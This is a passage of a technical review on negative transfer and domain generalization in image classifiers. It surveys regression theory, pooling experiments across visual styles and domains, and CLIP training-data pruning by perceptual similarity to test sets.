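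For linear regression, there are exact results on when negative transfer sets in. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, study the prediction of a number from p features, where the true answer is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ². The target domain and the out-of-domain data have different true weights, and S is again the squared distance between them. The calculation applies when p and the sample sizes are all large, with at least three target examples per feature. A target-only model then has an excess error of σ²p/(n − p), meaning error beyond the unavoidable noise. Three cases follow:

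- If S is at most σ²p/(n − p), pooling beats target-only training at any m.
- If S is between σ²p/(n − p) and σ²n/(n − p), pooling helps up to a certain m and hurts beyond it.
- If S is σ²n/(n − p) or more, pooling hurts from the first example.

The lower limit is the same rule as in the threshold example. Extra data can't hurt as long as the squared shift is no larger than the error from target-only training. Yang and colleagues simulate a case with 100 features, 300 target examples and σ = ½, where the two limits are 0.125 and 0.375. The turning points below come from their formula.

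| Squared distance S | Effect of pooling |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | Helps at every m |
| 0.18 | Helps up to about 836 out-of-domain examples, then hurts |
| 0.245 | Helps up to about 319, then hurts |
| 0.405 | Hurts at every m |

The simulated errors match the formula closely. Increasing S from 0.18 to 0.245 cuts the safe amount of extra data by more than half. The threshold example has no real counterpart to the range in which pooling always hurts, because its geometry is different. In one dimension, every shifted reading pushes the threshold the same way, and the square of the combined push is small at first. In 100 dimensions, each out-of-domain example also pushes the weights in its own direction. These pushes don't cancel, and their squared effect grows in proportion to m from the first example.

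Yang and colleagues separate a change in the distribution of features, such as a change of appearance, from a change in the rule that links features to answers. This distinction matters for sketches. In their model, pooling can do harm only if the rule changes. If the features have a different distribution but the true weights are the same, the bias disappears and pooling never does worse than target-only training. A different feature distribution can even help when there are fewer out-of-domain examples than target ones. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) gives a stronger result for another regression model, in which n shifted samples can be more useful for learning the target than n target samples, because the shifted samples put more weight on directions that target data rarely covers.

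The regression model assumes that one rule is right for both domains and that the learner can represent it. Under those assumptions, sketches should be safe to add, since a sketch of a horse is still a horse. The threshold classifier has no such rule available, because the best cut-off for one camera is wrong for the other. A neural network falls somewhere in between. It could in principle detect that a picture is a sketch and treat it differently, in which case the bias need not keep growing with m. Whether a given network learns to do so from thirty photographs has to be tested by experiment.

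Unlike the threshold classifier, large networks can often fit every training label exactly. Song, Gu and colleagues (2024) analyse a linear version of this case, with more features than examples, in *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning*. Their model uses the weights with the smallest norm that fit all the pooled labels exactly. They show that when the two domains have different true weights and the signal is weak compared with the noise, adding out-of-domain data always hurts in certain cases. With a stronger signal, pooling helps as long as the ratio of shift to signal stays below a threshold that they calculate.

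Some of that harm has little to do with domains. A model that fits every training label exactly also fits the noise in the labels. In the simplest version of this setting, where features are independent and have equal variance, even extra target data raises the error when the noise is stronger than the signal. Adding sketches to such a model's training set could therefore raise its error even if the sketches aren't misleading.

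The boundary between help and harm can also be sharp when a model reuses weights learned on another task instead of training on pooled data. *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* (2021) studies simple one-layer classifiers that reuse some of the weights learned on a source task. Transfer switches from negative to positive when the similarity between the source and target tasks passes a critical value. In a special case with squared loss and no regularization, reusing weights is a bad idea whenever the target task has more training data than the source.

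All of these models are linear or nearly so and use features fixed in advance, whereas an image network learns its features from the pooled data. Sketches might help it learn useful outlines that it could not learn from thirty photographs, which would be a larger benefit than averaging away noise. They might also shift its early layers towards line drawings and away from texture and colour, which would be a different harm from a displaced threshold. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists extending transfer theory from linear models to modern architectures among its open problems. For now, the only way to find out how many sketches a particular network can be trained on before its error on photographs rises is to train it and measure.

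## What happens when the training data contains no image of the test domain?

Someone who wants to recognise animals in photographs may have no labelled photographs, only sketches and paintings. Every training image is then out-of-domain. Negative transfer in the formal sense is rare here because the baseline, a classifier with no training data, can only guess. The practical question is whether a larger collection of sketches and paintings gives a lower error on photographs than a smaller one. The collection can grow by adding images from the same domains or from a new one.

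### More images from the same domains

Zhang and colleagues used the same small networks as De Silva and colleagues. They trained on images from two domains, increased the total number of images step by step, and measured the error on a third domain. CINIC-10 has only two parts, so they trained on one and tested on the other.

| Training images | Test images | Target error as the training set grew |
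|---|---|---|
| Birds and cats rotated by 0° and 60° | The same classes at small rotations, from 30° | Fell steadily |
| Birds and cats rotated by 0° and 60° | The same classes at large rotations, up to 150° | Fell, then rose |
| Birds and cats with blur of 0 and 3 | The same classes, mildly blurred | Fell steadily |
| Birds and cats with blur of 0 and 3 | The same classes with extreme blur, up to 20 | Fell, then rose |
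| Digits rotated by 0° and 30° | Digits rotated by 15° to 60° | Fell, but less and less as the test angle grew |
| One part of CINIC-10 (CIFAR-10 or ImageNet) | The other part | Fell steadily |
| Sketches and art (PACS) | Cartoons | Fell steeply |
| Sketches and quick drawings (DomainNet) | Infographics | Fell slightly and stayed high |
| Two of the two-class CIFAR-10 tasks | A third two-class task | Fell slightly or not at all |

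The clear rises in error came from the most extreme rotation and blur. A blur of 20 wipes out almost everything in such small pictures, so no classifier could do well on them. Changes of style are closer to what people meet in practice, and there more data helped either a lot or very little.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the rises to overfitting, meaning that the network learns the particular orientations or blur levels in its training set. A network with few training images may rely on crude cues that rotation does not change, such as the blue sky behind a bird. With more images, it may instead learn shapes in the two orientations it has seen, but those shapes would be useless at 135°. This explanation fits the curves, but the experiments did not test which features the networks used.

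The curves in the last row of the table are flat for a simpler reason. If a network learns to separate frogs from horses and deer from dogs, nothing in its training data determines whether a truck should get label 0 or label 1, so adding more frog images would not help.

Some of these curves are based on few test images. The PACS and DomainNet tests used 25 images, apparently per class, or about 100 across the four PACS classes. The DomainNet results also average only three runs. With so little data, a steep fall in accuracy would still be clear, but a gentle rise could easily go unnoticed.

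Zhang and colleagues also tried three common fixes on the bird-or-cat task, with test rotations of 30° and 135°. Tuning the training settings on held-out images from the training domains did not change the trends. Random cropping and flipping raised the error when the training set was small and lowered it when the set was large. Pretraining on ImageNet photographs lowered the error sharply from the start, but at 135°, the extreme case, the error still rose as the training set grew.

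### Is a test domain between the training domains safe?

Zhang and colleagues explain the patterns with the "convex hull" of the training domains, the set of all mixtures that one could make from them. With sketches and paintings, the hull contains pure sketches, pure paintings and every blend, such as 70% sketches and 30% paintings. If the test domain is in the hull, their theorem gives

target error ≤ Σ αᵢRᵢ + 2ε + c,

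and if it is outside,

target error ≤ Σ αᵢRᵢ + ε + δ + c.

Here Rᵢ is the classifier's error on training domain i, and αᵢ is that domain's share in the mixture closest to the test domain. ε is the largest divergence between any two mixtures of the training domains, measured much as in Ben-David and colleagues, and δ is the divergence between the test domain and the closest mixture. The last term, c, measures how much the correct labeling differs between domains, and it is zero if the labeling is the same in all of them. Zhang and colleagues call a domain out-of-distribution only if it differs from every mixture by more than ε. In that case δ is larger than ε, and the bound for domains outside the hull is the looser of the two.

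A looser upper bound means only that success is less certain. Suppose the average error on the training domains is 10%, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.3 and c is zero. The theorem then limits the error to 30% inside the hull and 50% outside it. The true error could be 12% in both cases, and it could be falling in both as the training set grows.

Neither bound includes the size of the training set. As training images are added, only the error on the training domains should change, and it normally falls, so both bounds fall and then level off. This is compatible with an error on the test domain that falls steadily or stays flat, but it gives no reason for that error to rise, which is the pattern that most needs explaining.

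The definition of the hull also fits the experiments poorly. The networks did well on images rotated by 30°, but that domain is not in the hull, because a mixture of upright images and images rotated by 60° contains no image rotated by 30°. The looser requirement that the test domain be within ε of some mixture is easy to meet, but it can make the bound useless. If the family of networks is flexible enough to tell upright pictures from rotated ones, ε is close to its maximum of 2, so every test domain meets the requirement and the bound on the error exceeds 100%. Zhang and colleagues report no estimates of ε or δ, so their experiments do not test the theorem. The hull doesn't explain the CINIC-10 result either. With a single training domain, the hull contains only that domain, so the test images are outside it, yet the error fell steadily. Zhang and colleagues say this happened because the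 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images are not very different, which is probably right, but that explanation relies on the similarity of the domains and doesn't need the hull.

Some evidence suggests that networks do well on domains that fall between their training domains. Zhang and colleagues compared ten training algorithms on digits at six angles from 0° to 75°, training on five angles and testing on the sixth. The algorithms mostly did well at the four inner angles, which have a training angle on either side, and all did poorly at 0° and 75°.

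However, this does not hold for every kind of shift. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) applied one kind of shift to a dataset at increasing strengths. They trained networks on clean images plus images at one strength, then tested them at every strength. For digits with random noise, training on clean and very noisy images gave good accuracy at all levels in between. For rotated digits, networks trained at 0° and 80° could do worse at the smallest angles than networks trained on upright digits alone. A third dataset imitated photographs taken in the dark, with CIFAR-10 images at ten levels of darkness and graininess. Adding images from level 5 helped at all the milder levels, but adding images from level 10 lowered accuracy at the milder levels and even on clean images.

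Li and colleagues divided 60,000 digits among the training domains, so for networks trained on two domains, digits from the second domain replaced half of the clean ones. Digits are easy to classify, so the remaining 30,000 clean examples should be plenty, and the harm at small angles probably comes from the 80° digits. If the images in the darkened-photograph experiment were divided the same way, part of the loss on clean images could come from training on fewer of them.

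Accuracy can drop very fast outside the trained range. Li and colleagues also trained small networks with plain pooling on clean digits and digits at the faintest of ten noise levels. The networks that did best at level 4 got 78% of digits right at that level, 48% at level 5 and 27% at level 6, while guessing gives 10%. The 78% is slightly inflated because the networks were chosen by their accuracy at level 4, but a small increase in distance from the training data clearly made a large difference.

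### More domains

Adding a training domain usually also adds images, so a gain in accuracy could come from variety or from quantity. Fixing the total number of images separates the two effects. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a protocol that does this for rotated, coloured digits. It divides a fixed number of images among 3 to 17 training domains, so each added domain leaves fewer images for the others.

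*Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* (2022) includes a smaller test of this kind on PACS and three other benchmarks, each with four domains. With roughly the same number of training images, average accuracy on the unseen domain was 66.5% with three training domains and 57.4% with two. This nine-point difference has more than one possible cause. The two-domain figure averages over every pair of the three training domains, so the most useful domain was missing in a third of the cases. The training method also compares domains with one another, and it has less to compare with only two.

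*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiments on this question. Its theory assumes that training and test domains are random draws from one large population of domains. Under that assumption, one part of the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of training domains. The researchers tested the effect of k on PACS, Office-Home (65 kinds of household and office object in four styles) and Digits-DG (four datasets of digits), using a pretrained ResNet-18. They trained it on one, two and three real domains, and then on three real domains plus three artificial ones, which they counted as six. They made the artificial domains with MixStyle, which blends the feature statistics of two real domains and so adds variety but no new images.

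In most cases, the measured gap between the error on the test domain and the average training error on the source domains shrank as the number of domains grew. This gap can shrink without any gain in accuracy. Suppose a network trained only on sketches makes no mistakes on its training images and gets 30% of photographs wrong, while a network trained on three domains gets 5% of its training images and 32% of photographs wrong. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 27, although the second network is worse at photographs. Some rise in training error is likely, because fitting three styles at once is harder than fitting one. The results are evidence that training error becomes a better guide to test error as domains are added, but only weak evidence that accuracy rises.

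There were two exceptions. With PACS photographs as the test domain, the gap rose and fell without a clear trend, and with Office-Home clip art it hardly depended on the number of domains. Wang and colleagues suggest that the photographs are already close to one of the training domains and that the clip art is far from all of them. Both explanations are guesses made after seeing the results, but they suggest that the gap depends on which domains are used rather than how many.

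### Which domain to add

*CIFAR-10-Warehouse* (Sun, Leng and colleagues, 2023) tests networks on far more domains than the usual benchmarks contain. It has 180 test sets with the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Of these, 143 came from search engines and photo sites, 95 through ordinary searches and 48 with the word "cartoon" added, and the other 37 came from an image generator. For training, the researchers built four more sets of 4,000 to 4,900 images each: generated photographs, generated cartoons, and photographs and cartoons from the search engine Yandex. The table gives the accuracy of plain pooling with ResNet-18 as training sets are added. The figures for photographs and cartoons are simple averages over the websites that supplied the test images.

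| Training sets | Images | Web photographs | Web cartoons | All 180 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated photographs | 4,000 | 80.7% | 44.5% | 72.3% |
| + generated cartoons | 8,000 | 79.4% | 56.7% | 76.0% |
| + Yandex photographs | 12,857 | 89.8% | 62.4% | 83.5% |
| + Yandex cartoons | 16,901 | 91.1% | 75.7% | 87.9% |

The table's last column improves with each new domain, but the other columns show that each domain mostly helped on the test images that resembled it. The generated cartoons raised accuracy on web cartoons by 12 points, while accuracy on web photographs slipped by about one point. Accuracy fell on all seven sources of photographs, by between 0.8 and 2 points. The slip could still be chance, because the seven figures come from the same few networks and the overall average varied by about 3 points between runs with a single training set. The Yandex photographs then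 added 10 points on photographs, and the Yandex cartoons added 13 points on cartoons.

Each training set also added thousands of images, so the table alone can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Sun and colleagues' tests with single training sets suggest that the choice of source matters a great deal. With the 4,044 Yandex cartoons alone, one of the five training methods they tried averaged 83% over the 180 test sets. Plain pooling needed three other training sets and more than three times as many images to reach that level. The cartoons worked better partly because networks trained on them still did fairly well on photographs, while networks trained on photographs did badly on cartoons.

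The clearest case of harm from a new domain comes from Chinese characters. In *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2023) trained networks on printed characters and tested them on scanned handwriting from 720 people. The printed images covered 100 characters in three domains of about 9,300 images each: standard fonts, distorted fonts and fonts that imitate handwriting. They trained on two of these domains, then added the third and trained again, both by simply pooling the images and with 17 specialised methods.

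The training data contained no real handwriting, which was the test domain. Adding the handwriting-style fonts raised accuracy on real handwriting for all 18 methods. Adding the standard fonts or the distorted fonts instead lowered it for plain pooling and some of the other methods, even though the training set grew by half.

The cause is fairly clear for the standard fonts. Networks trained on the other two kinds of font already read standard fonts with 99.5% accuracy, so they had almost nothing left to learn from them. The extra images could still take up a third of the average loss and pull the network towards neat print. The handwriting-style fonts were the hardest of the three for networks trained on the other two, with an accuracy of 87%. They were also the closest to the target, so training on them gave the network new information that was relevant to the target.

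How close two domains are can also depend on features that people hardly notice. When the images kept their original shades of grey, a model trained by plain pooling on all three kinds of font classified only 16% of the handwritten characters correctly. After the experimenters converted every image to black and white, the figure rose to 61%. The conversion kept the strokes the same but removed the uneven ink of the scans, which the printed characters did not have. This uneven ink was the largest difference between the domains, and comparing the shapes of the characters would not have revealed it.

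On ordinary objects the harm was less clear. Zhang, Zhang and Liu also used DomainNet, with sketches as the test domain. They started from paintings and quick drawings, or from clip art and infographics, and added the remaining domains one at a time until the training set had all five. From both starting points, some of the specialised methods lost accuracy at some stage as domains were added. They report plain pooling as a failure only on the Chinese characters. Mostly different methods failed on the two datasets, so some of the losses were probably caused by particular methods and not by the added images.

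Results from older experiments are similarly mixed. *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020) describes a method that repaints training images in the style of other training domains. Only one or two source domains mattered for each test domain, and which ones varied. Using all three was nearly as good as using the best selection, so the unhelpful domains did little damage on those benchmarks. *Domain-Agnostic Few-Shot Classification by Learning Disparate Modulators* (2019) reports more harm. Its models trained on two, four or six datasets, added in order of size, and then learned new classes from a few examples. Extra datasets often lowered accuracy for every method tried. The example highlighted there is CIFAR-100, which was itself one of the training datasets, so that case is closer to adding sketches to a set of photographs than to having no photographs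 at all.

Across these experiments, a new domain helped most when it was closer to the test domain than anything already in the training set, as the handwriting-style fonts and the Yandex photographs were. A domain far from the test images usually had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy, as the standard fonts did for handwriting and the darkest photographs did for mildly dark ones. The experimenters mostly judged closeness by eye or from their search terms, sometimes only after seeing which domain had helped, which weakens the evidence, but it is still enough to guide a choice. Someone who has thousands of sketches and no photographs should probably add realistic generated pictures, or failing that paintings, before collecting more sketches.

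## What do splits by similarity to the test images show?

In most of the experiments above, people judged by eye which training domains were close to the test images. A pretrained network can instead score each training image by the perceptual similarity between that image's embedding and those of the test images. An experimenter can then sort a web collection that has no domain labels, delete the images least like the test set, and retrain. If those images cause negative transfer, removing them should raise accuracy.

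In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) started with about 200 million training images and removed the half least similar to the test images. Accuracy barely fell, and on sketches it rose by 1.6 percentage points.

### How the method works

Perceptual similarity s(x, t) is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of two images x and t. It can range from −1 to 1, and identical images score 1. Given a training set D and a test set T, each training image x gets the score

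s_train(x) = max over all t in T of s(x, t),

and each test image t gets the score

s_test(t) = max over all x in D of s(x, t).

The training score determines the order in which training images are deleted. The test score measures how well the training set covers a single test image.

1. Compute an embedding for every training image and every test image.
2. Give each training image its score, which is its highest similarity to any test image.
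3. Sort the training images by score.
4. Delete a fixed number from one end of the list. Near-pruning starts with the most similar images and far-pruning with the least similar. A control deletes the same number at random.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images and measure its accuracy on the test set.

Suppose the test set consists of a sketch of a dog and a sketch of a guitar, and the training set has four images with these invented similarities:

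| Training image | Similarity to dog sketch | Similarity to guitar sketch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing of a dog | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Photograph of a dog | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Photograph of a guitar | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Scan of a receipt | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Near-pruning deletes the drawing of the dog first, and the dog sketch's test score drops from 0.90 to 0.60. Far-pruning deletes the receipt first, and neither test score changes.

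### Deleting the nearest and the farthest images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues started from LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller LAION list. They could still download 377 million of its images, and removing copies and images with very similar content left just under 200 million. They measured similarity with the image half of a CLIP network called ViT-B/16+.

Similarity to the training data predicted accuracy well. A CLIP network trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the ImageNet-Sketch images whose nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near copy in the training set. The similar training images may not have caused this difference, because a typical, clearly drawn dog is both easy to classify and likely to resemble something on the web. Deleting the similar images and retraining is a more direct test.

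They ran the deletion experiment twice, once with ImageNet's validation photographs as the test set and once with ImageNet-Sketch. Each time they deleted 50, 100 or 150 million images, choosing those most similar to the test images, those least similar or a random sample, and trained a new CLIP ViT-B/32 on each remaining set. The image half of this network is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and processes them as a sequence.

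Near-pruning lowered accuracy much faster than random deletion did. Under far-pruning, accuracy stayed level until about 100 million images remained, and its peak was slightly higher than the accuracy of the network trained on the whole pool. The table gives accuracies for several training sets of 100 million images. The last column is the average accuracy over six test sets: ImageNet's validation photographs, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, and the photograph sets ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet.

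| Training set | Images (millions) | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 400 | 62.9% | 49.4% | 73.5% | 51.1% |
| LAION without duplicates | 200 | 62.1% | 48.6% | 72.6% | 50.7% |
| Half nearest to ImageNet-Sketch | 100 | 62.3% | 50.2% | 72.7% | 50.4% |
| Half nearest to ImageNet photographs | 100 | 62.8% | 47.5% | 70.4% | 50.1% |
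| Half nearest to all six test sets | 100 | 62.8% | 49.2% | 72.3% | 50.7% |
| 100 million from stricter de-duplication | 100 | 52.2% | 41.7% | 67.1% | 43.7% |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues released a "core set" of 100 million images, a quarter of LAION-400M, which they built by far-pruning against all six test sets at once. A model trained on it matches the average accuracy of one trained on a set twice its size. The last row of the table is for another set of 100 million images, made by removing redundant pictures without using any test set. Training on that set gave an average seven points lower.

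Far-pruning worked less well on the list that still contained duplicates. The 100 million images nearest to the six test sets averaged 48.7%, about two points below the core set drawn from the cleaned pool. Copies of the same few relevant pictures probably made up part of the 100 million.

Removing the 100 million most distant training images raised the network's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 1.6 points. This is a negative transfer gap measured by removal, with training on the remaining 100 million images as the baseline. On ImageNet photographs, the gap is 0.7 points.

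Gaps this small could be due to chance, and the tables can't rule that out because they give one accuracy per training set and no spread between runs. Four other runs in the same study offer a rough check. In each, Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted less than 0.2% of the 200 million images, chosen for their closeness to test sets other than ImageNet-Sketch. These deletions should hardly matter for sketches, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch stayed between 48.4% and 49.0%. A gain of 1.6 points is much larger than that 0.6-point spread, so it is probably real. The gain of 0.7 points on photographs is less certain, because the same four runs varied by about 0.4 points there. On ObjectNet, all four runs scored between 1.4 and 2 points below the model trained on the full pool for no obvious reason, so differences of that size mean little there.

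The comparison may understate the harm a little. Every network trained for 32 passes over its own data in batches of 33,600 images, so the one trained on the full pool made about 190,000 weight updates and the one trained on half of it made about 95,000. The network trained on half the pool matched the other with half as many updates. It might have done somewhat better with an equal number, although the experiment did not test this.

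The hundred million distant images did not improve accuracy and lowered it by at most a point or two, on a test set that guided the selection. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that these images "act more like noise in the training data", but their results fit better with images that were useless but nearly harmless.

This effect is much milder than the one De Silva and colleagues found when they added ships and trucks to a training set for birds and cats. One likely reason is that those trucks carried false labels, whereas a receipt in CLIP's training data comes with a caption that more or less describes it. The receipt image takes up some of the network's capacity and training time, but it doesn't teach the network anything false about dogs. CLIP also had far more relevant data. After far-pruning, it still had 100 million images, including the ones closest to the test set, while the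 small networks had 100 target images.

### Deleting only the closest images

Near-pruning deletes at least 50 million images at a time, many only loosely related to the test set. The study's main experiment was more selective. CLIP networks trained on LAION do far better on sketches than networks trained on ImageNet, and LAION contains many more sketches. LAION-400M has near copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while ImageNet's training photographs include near copies of 0.04%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues wanted to know whether such close matches explain CLIP's advantage.

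For each test image, they found its highest similarity to any ImageNet training photograph and used this as a limit. They then deleted every LAION image that exceeded the limit for at least one test image. In the invented example, if ImageNet contained just the photographs of the dog and the guitar, the limits would be 0.60 for the dog sketch and 0.55 for the guitar sketch, and they would delete only the drawing of the dog.

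They first added ImageNet's training photographs to LAION, so that the pool contained ImageNet's nearest match for each test image. After the deletion, each test image's nearest match in the pool was exactly as close as its nearest match in ImageNet.

| Test set | What it contains | Images deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Photographs from the same source as the training set | 377,340 | 68.7% | 68.6% |
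| ImageNet-V2 | Photographs from a later repeat of the collection | 274,325 | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an ImageNet-trained network found hard | 138,852 | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ObjectNet | Objects in odd positions or from odd angles | 266,025 | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | 5,735,749 | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 8,342,783 | 50.2% | 44.8% |

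Accuracy fell by more than half a percentage point only on the two test sets with unusual styles. Deleting the close matches for all six test sets at once, about 12 million images, resulted in accuracies of 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 67.9% on ImageNet-R.

These losses are much smaller than CLIP's advantage over networks trained on ImageNet alone. A plot of those networks' accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch against their accuracy on ImageNet photographs gives points close to a line, on which 68.3% on the photographs corresponds to about 14% on the sketches. The CLIP network trained without the closest matches also got 68.3% on the photographs, but it got 44.8% on the sketches. Most of the 30-point difference must therefore come from something other than the closest matches, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest the scale and diversity of the data.

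These losses are large, though, compared with the effect of far-pruning. When the pool excluded ImageNet's photographs, deleting the 8 million closest matches, about 4% of the images, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 48.6% to 43.2%. Deleting the 100 million most distant images, about half of the same pool, raised accuracy from 48.6% to 50.2%.

The experiment also leaves many similar images in the training data, because the rule limits how close an image may come to the test set but not how many images may come almost that close. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted the images whose similarity to a test image exceeded 90% of that test image's limit. For ImageNet-Sketch, the pruned LAION pool had 8.9 million such images, 68 times as many as the 131,000 in ImageNet. If the network learns what a sketched dog looks like from many fairly similar drawings, the resulting gain would appear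 in this experiment as an effect of scale rather than similarity.

The rule also keeps most drawings of other objects. If a test image shows a sketched dog, the rule deletes closely matching sketches of dogs but leaves most sketches of cats and chairs, and a network could learn from these how line drawings relate to photographs. For these reasons, Mayilvahanan and colleagues do not claim to have measured how CLIP handles a domain that is missing from its training set. That would require deleting every sketch, which *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) attempted with a style classifier.

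### Other targets and another network

Far-pruning might instead work because the images far from ImageNet-Sketch are bad in general, for example blurry or badly captioned, and would hurt accuracy on any task. Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked this by testing the same networks on two digit datasets very unlike ImageNet, MNIST and SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs). In several cases the pattern reversed, and deleting the images nearest to the ImageNet test sets raised accuracy on digits while deleting the farthest lowered it.

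So an image's usefulness depends on the target, as one would expect if distance from the target matters, and the distant images were not bad in general. The reversal is also weak evidence that ImageNet-like images slightly lower accuracy on digits, but with one run per training set and a target so far from most of the data, the results may vary a good deal by chance.

They also near-pruned and far-pruned ImageNet's training images and trained ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on what remained. Deleting similar images again lowered accuracy more than deleting dissimilar or random ones, but the order of deletion mattered less than it had for CLIP.

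This can't be attributed to network size, because the two experiments also differ in training data, loss function and kind of network. ImageNet is curated, and nearly every image shows one of the 1,000 classes in the test, so it has no equivalent of LAION's receipts to delete. It also has very few sketches, so the photographs most similar to the ImageNet-Sketch test images are not much more similar to them than the rest.

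### Weak points of the method

Perceptual similarity combines style and content, which is the most serious limitation for studying negative transfer. A sketch of a horse differs from a photograph of a horse in style, while a photograph of a receipt differs in content. Far-pruning against ImageNet probably deletes receipts, logos and screenshots well before drawings of horses, so its results concern irrelevant content more than sketches of the right animals.

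The table of core sets gives slight evidence of an effect of style. Training on the 100 million images nearest to ImageNet photographs gave lower accuracy than training on the full pool, by 1.1 points on sketches and 2.2 points on renditions, so the selection had probably removed some drawings. Accuracy on photographs rose by 0.7 points. The missing drawings are unlikely to have caused all of that rise, because the selection removed half of the pool, but even if they did, drawings did very little harm.

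The ranking also depends on the embedding. Mayilvahanan and colleagues recomputed the similarity between ImageNet's training photographs and each test set with a larger CLIP network. The rank correlation between the original and recomputed similarities ranged from 0.80 for ObjectNet to 0.93 for ImageNet's validation photographs. This suggests that the size of the network matters little, but both networks are CLIP models and could easily miss the same differences between images. In the Chinese character experiments, uneven ink in the scans made a large difference to accuracy, and an embedding learned from captions might well ignore it. Two images can be close in such an embedding and still belong to domains that a classifier treats very differently.

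Selecting the core set uses the test images, though not their labels, so it deliberately breaks the rule that test images play no part in training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues offer the core set as a tool for studying what drives accuracy, not as a general way to shrink datasets. In practice, someone would have to choose images without seeing the test set, which is harder. The gain was also specific to the test set that guided the selection. Training on the half nearest to ImageNet-Sketch raised accuracy by 1.6 points on that set, gave no gain on ImageNet-R, and lowered accuracy by about a point on ImageNet-A.

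Finally, pruning by similarity changes how many images of each subject remain. De Silva and colleagues kept the classes in fixed proportions as they added images, but the similarity procedure does not. If LAION has many images close to the dog photographs in a test set and few close to the accordions, near-pruning will remove mostly dog images. Part of the loss under near-pruning could then come from the uneven mix of subjects left in the training set. This matters most for the ResNet-18 experiment, because a classifier trained on labelled photographs does badly on any class that has lost most of its examples.

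### Splitting the test images instead

Researchers can also split the test set by similarity and leave the training data unchanged. This takes far less compute because they don't have to retrain a network for every split. However, it shows only which test images a network gets wrong, not which training images lowered its accuracy.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, split five domain generalization benchmarks, including PACS and DomainNet. They took a CLIP model pretrained on LAION-400M, fine-tuned it on several domains, and tested it on another. They first sorted the test images by similarity to their nearest neighbour in LAION-400M. This similarity predicted accuracy only weakly, unlike in the work of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who did not fine-tune their networks.

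A measure they call alignment predicted accuracy much better. It is the cosine similarity between the embedding of a test image and the embedding of its correct label, written as a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", computed before any fine-tuning. They discarded images below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the picture often contained the label as text, and split the rest at 0.21.

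| Network | Aligned images | Misaligned images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP, no fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| Fine-tuned by plain pooling | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuned with CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuned on all domains, including the target | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Alignment is a strong predictor partly because CLIP picks the label whose embedding is closest to that of the image, so an image close to its correct label is usually one that CLIP already gets right. Teterwak and colleagues also chose the cut at 0.21 after seeing where accuracy began to climb, which makes the two halves look more different. Some of the misaligned images are hard even for the network that had seen the target domain in training, which did 15 points worse on them than on the aligned images, compared with 24 points for plain pooling.

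Images are often misaligned because of their composition. Alignment was generally higher when the labelled object took up more of the picture, and the misaligned car images included many in which the car was a small detail in a scene of historical buildings. Style mattered less than one might expect. Most of DomainNet's clip art counted as aligned, probably because clip art is common on the web.

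The table also clearly shows negative transfer. Fine-tuning by plain pooling on other domains gave accuracy six points lower on average than leaving the pretrained network unchanged. This can happen even without target images in training, because the baseline here is a good pretrained network. On four of the five benchmarks, pooling lowered accuracy by 10.6 to 11.8 points on the aligned images and by 3.8 to 5.2 points on the misaligned ones. On the fifth, TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife camera pictures, it raised accuracy on both halves. The pretrained network reached only 33% overall there, so there was less accuracy to lose.

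Teterwak and colleagues attribute such losses on aligned images to forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites useful pretrained features. The CLIPood row supports this explanation. CLIPood keeps the network's weights and outputs close to their pretrained values, and with the same out-of-domain images it beat the untouched network by more than six points.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, split ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R using a classifier. For each test set, they trained the classifier to tell its images from ImageNet images. They used it to put test images that could plausibly have come from ImageNet into an "in-support" split and the others into an "out-of-support" split. They then compared 55 networks pretrained on other data and fine-tuned on ImageNet with the line for networks trained on ImageNet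 alone.

Pretraining helped much more on the out-of-support sketches and renditions than on the in-support ones. It hardly helped on either split of ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's. No pretrained network beat the line by more than 1.8 points there, not even one with a billion weights that was pretrained on two billion captioned images.

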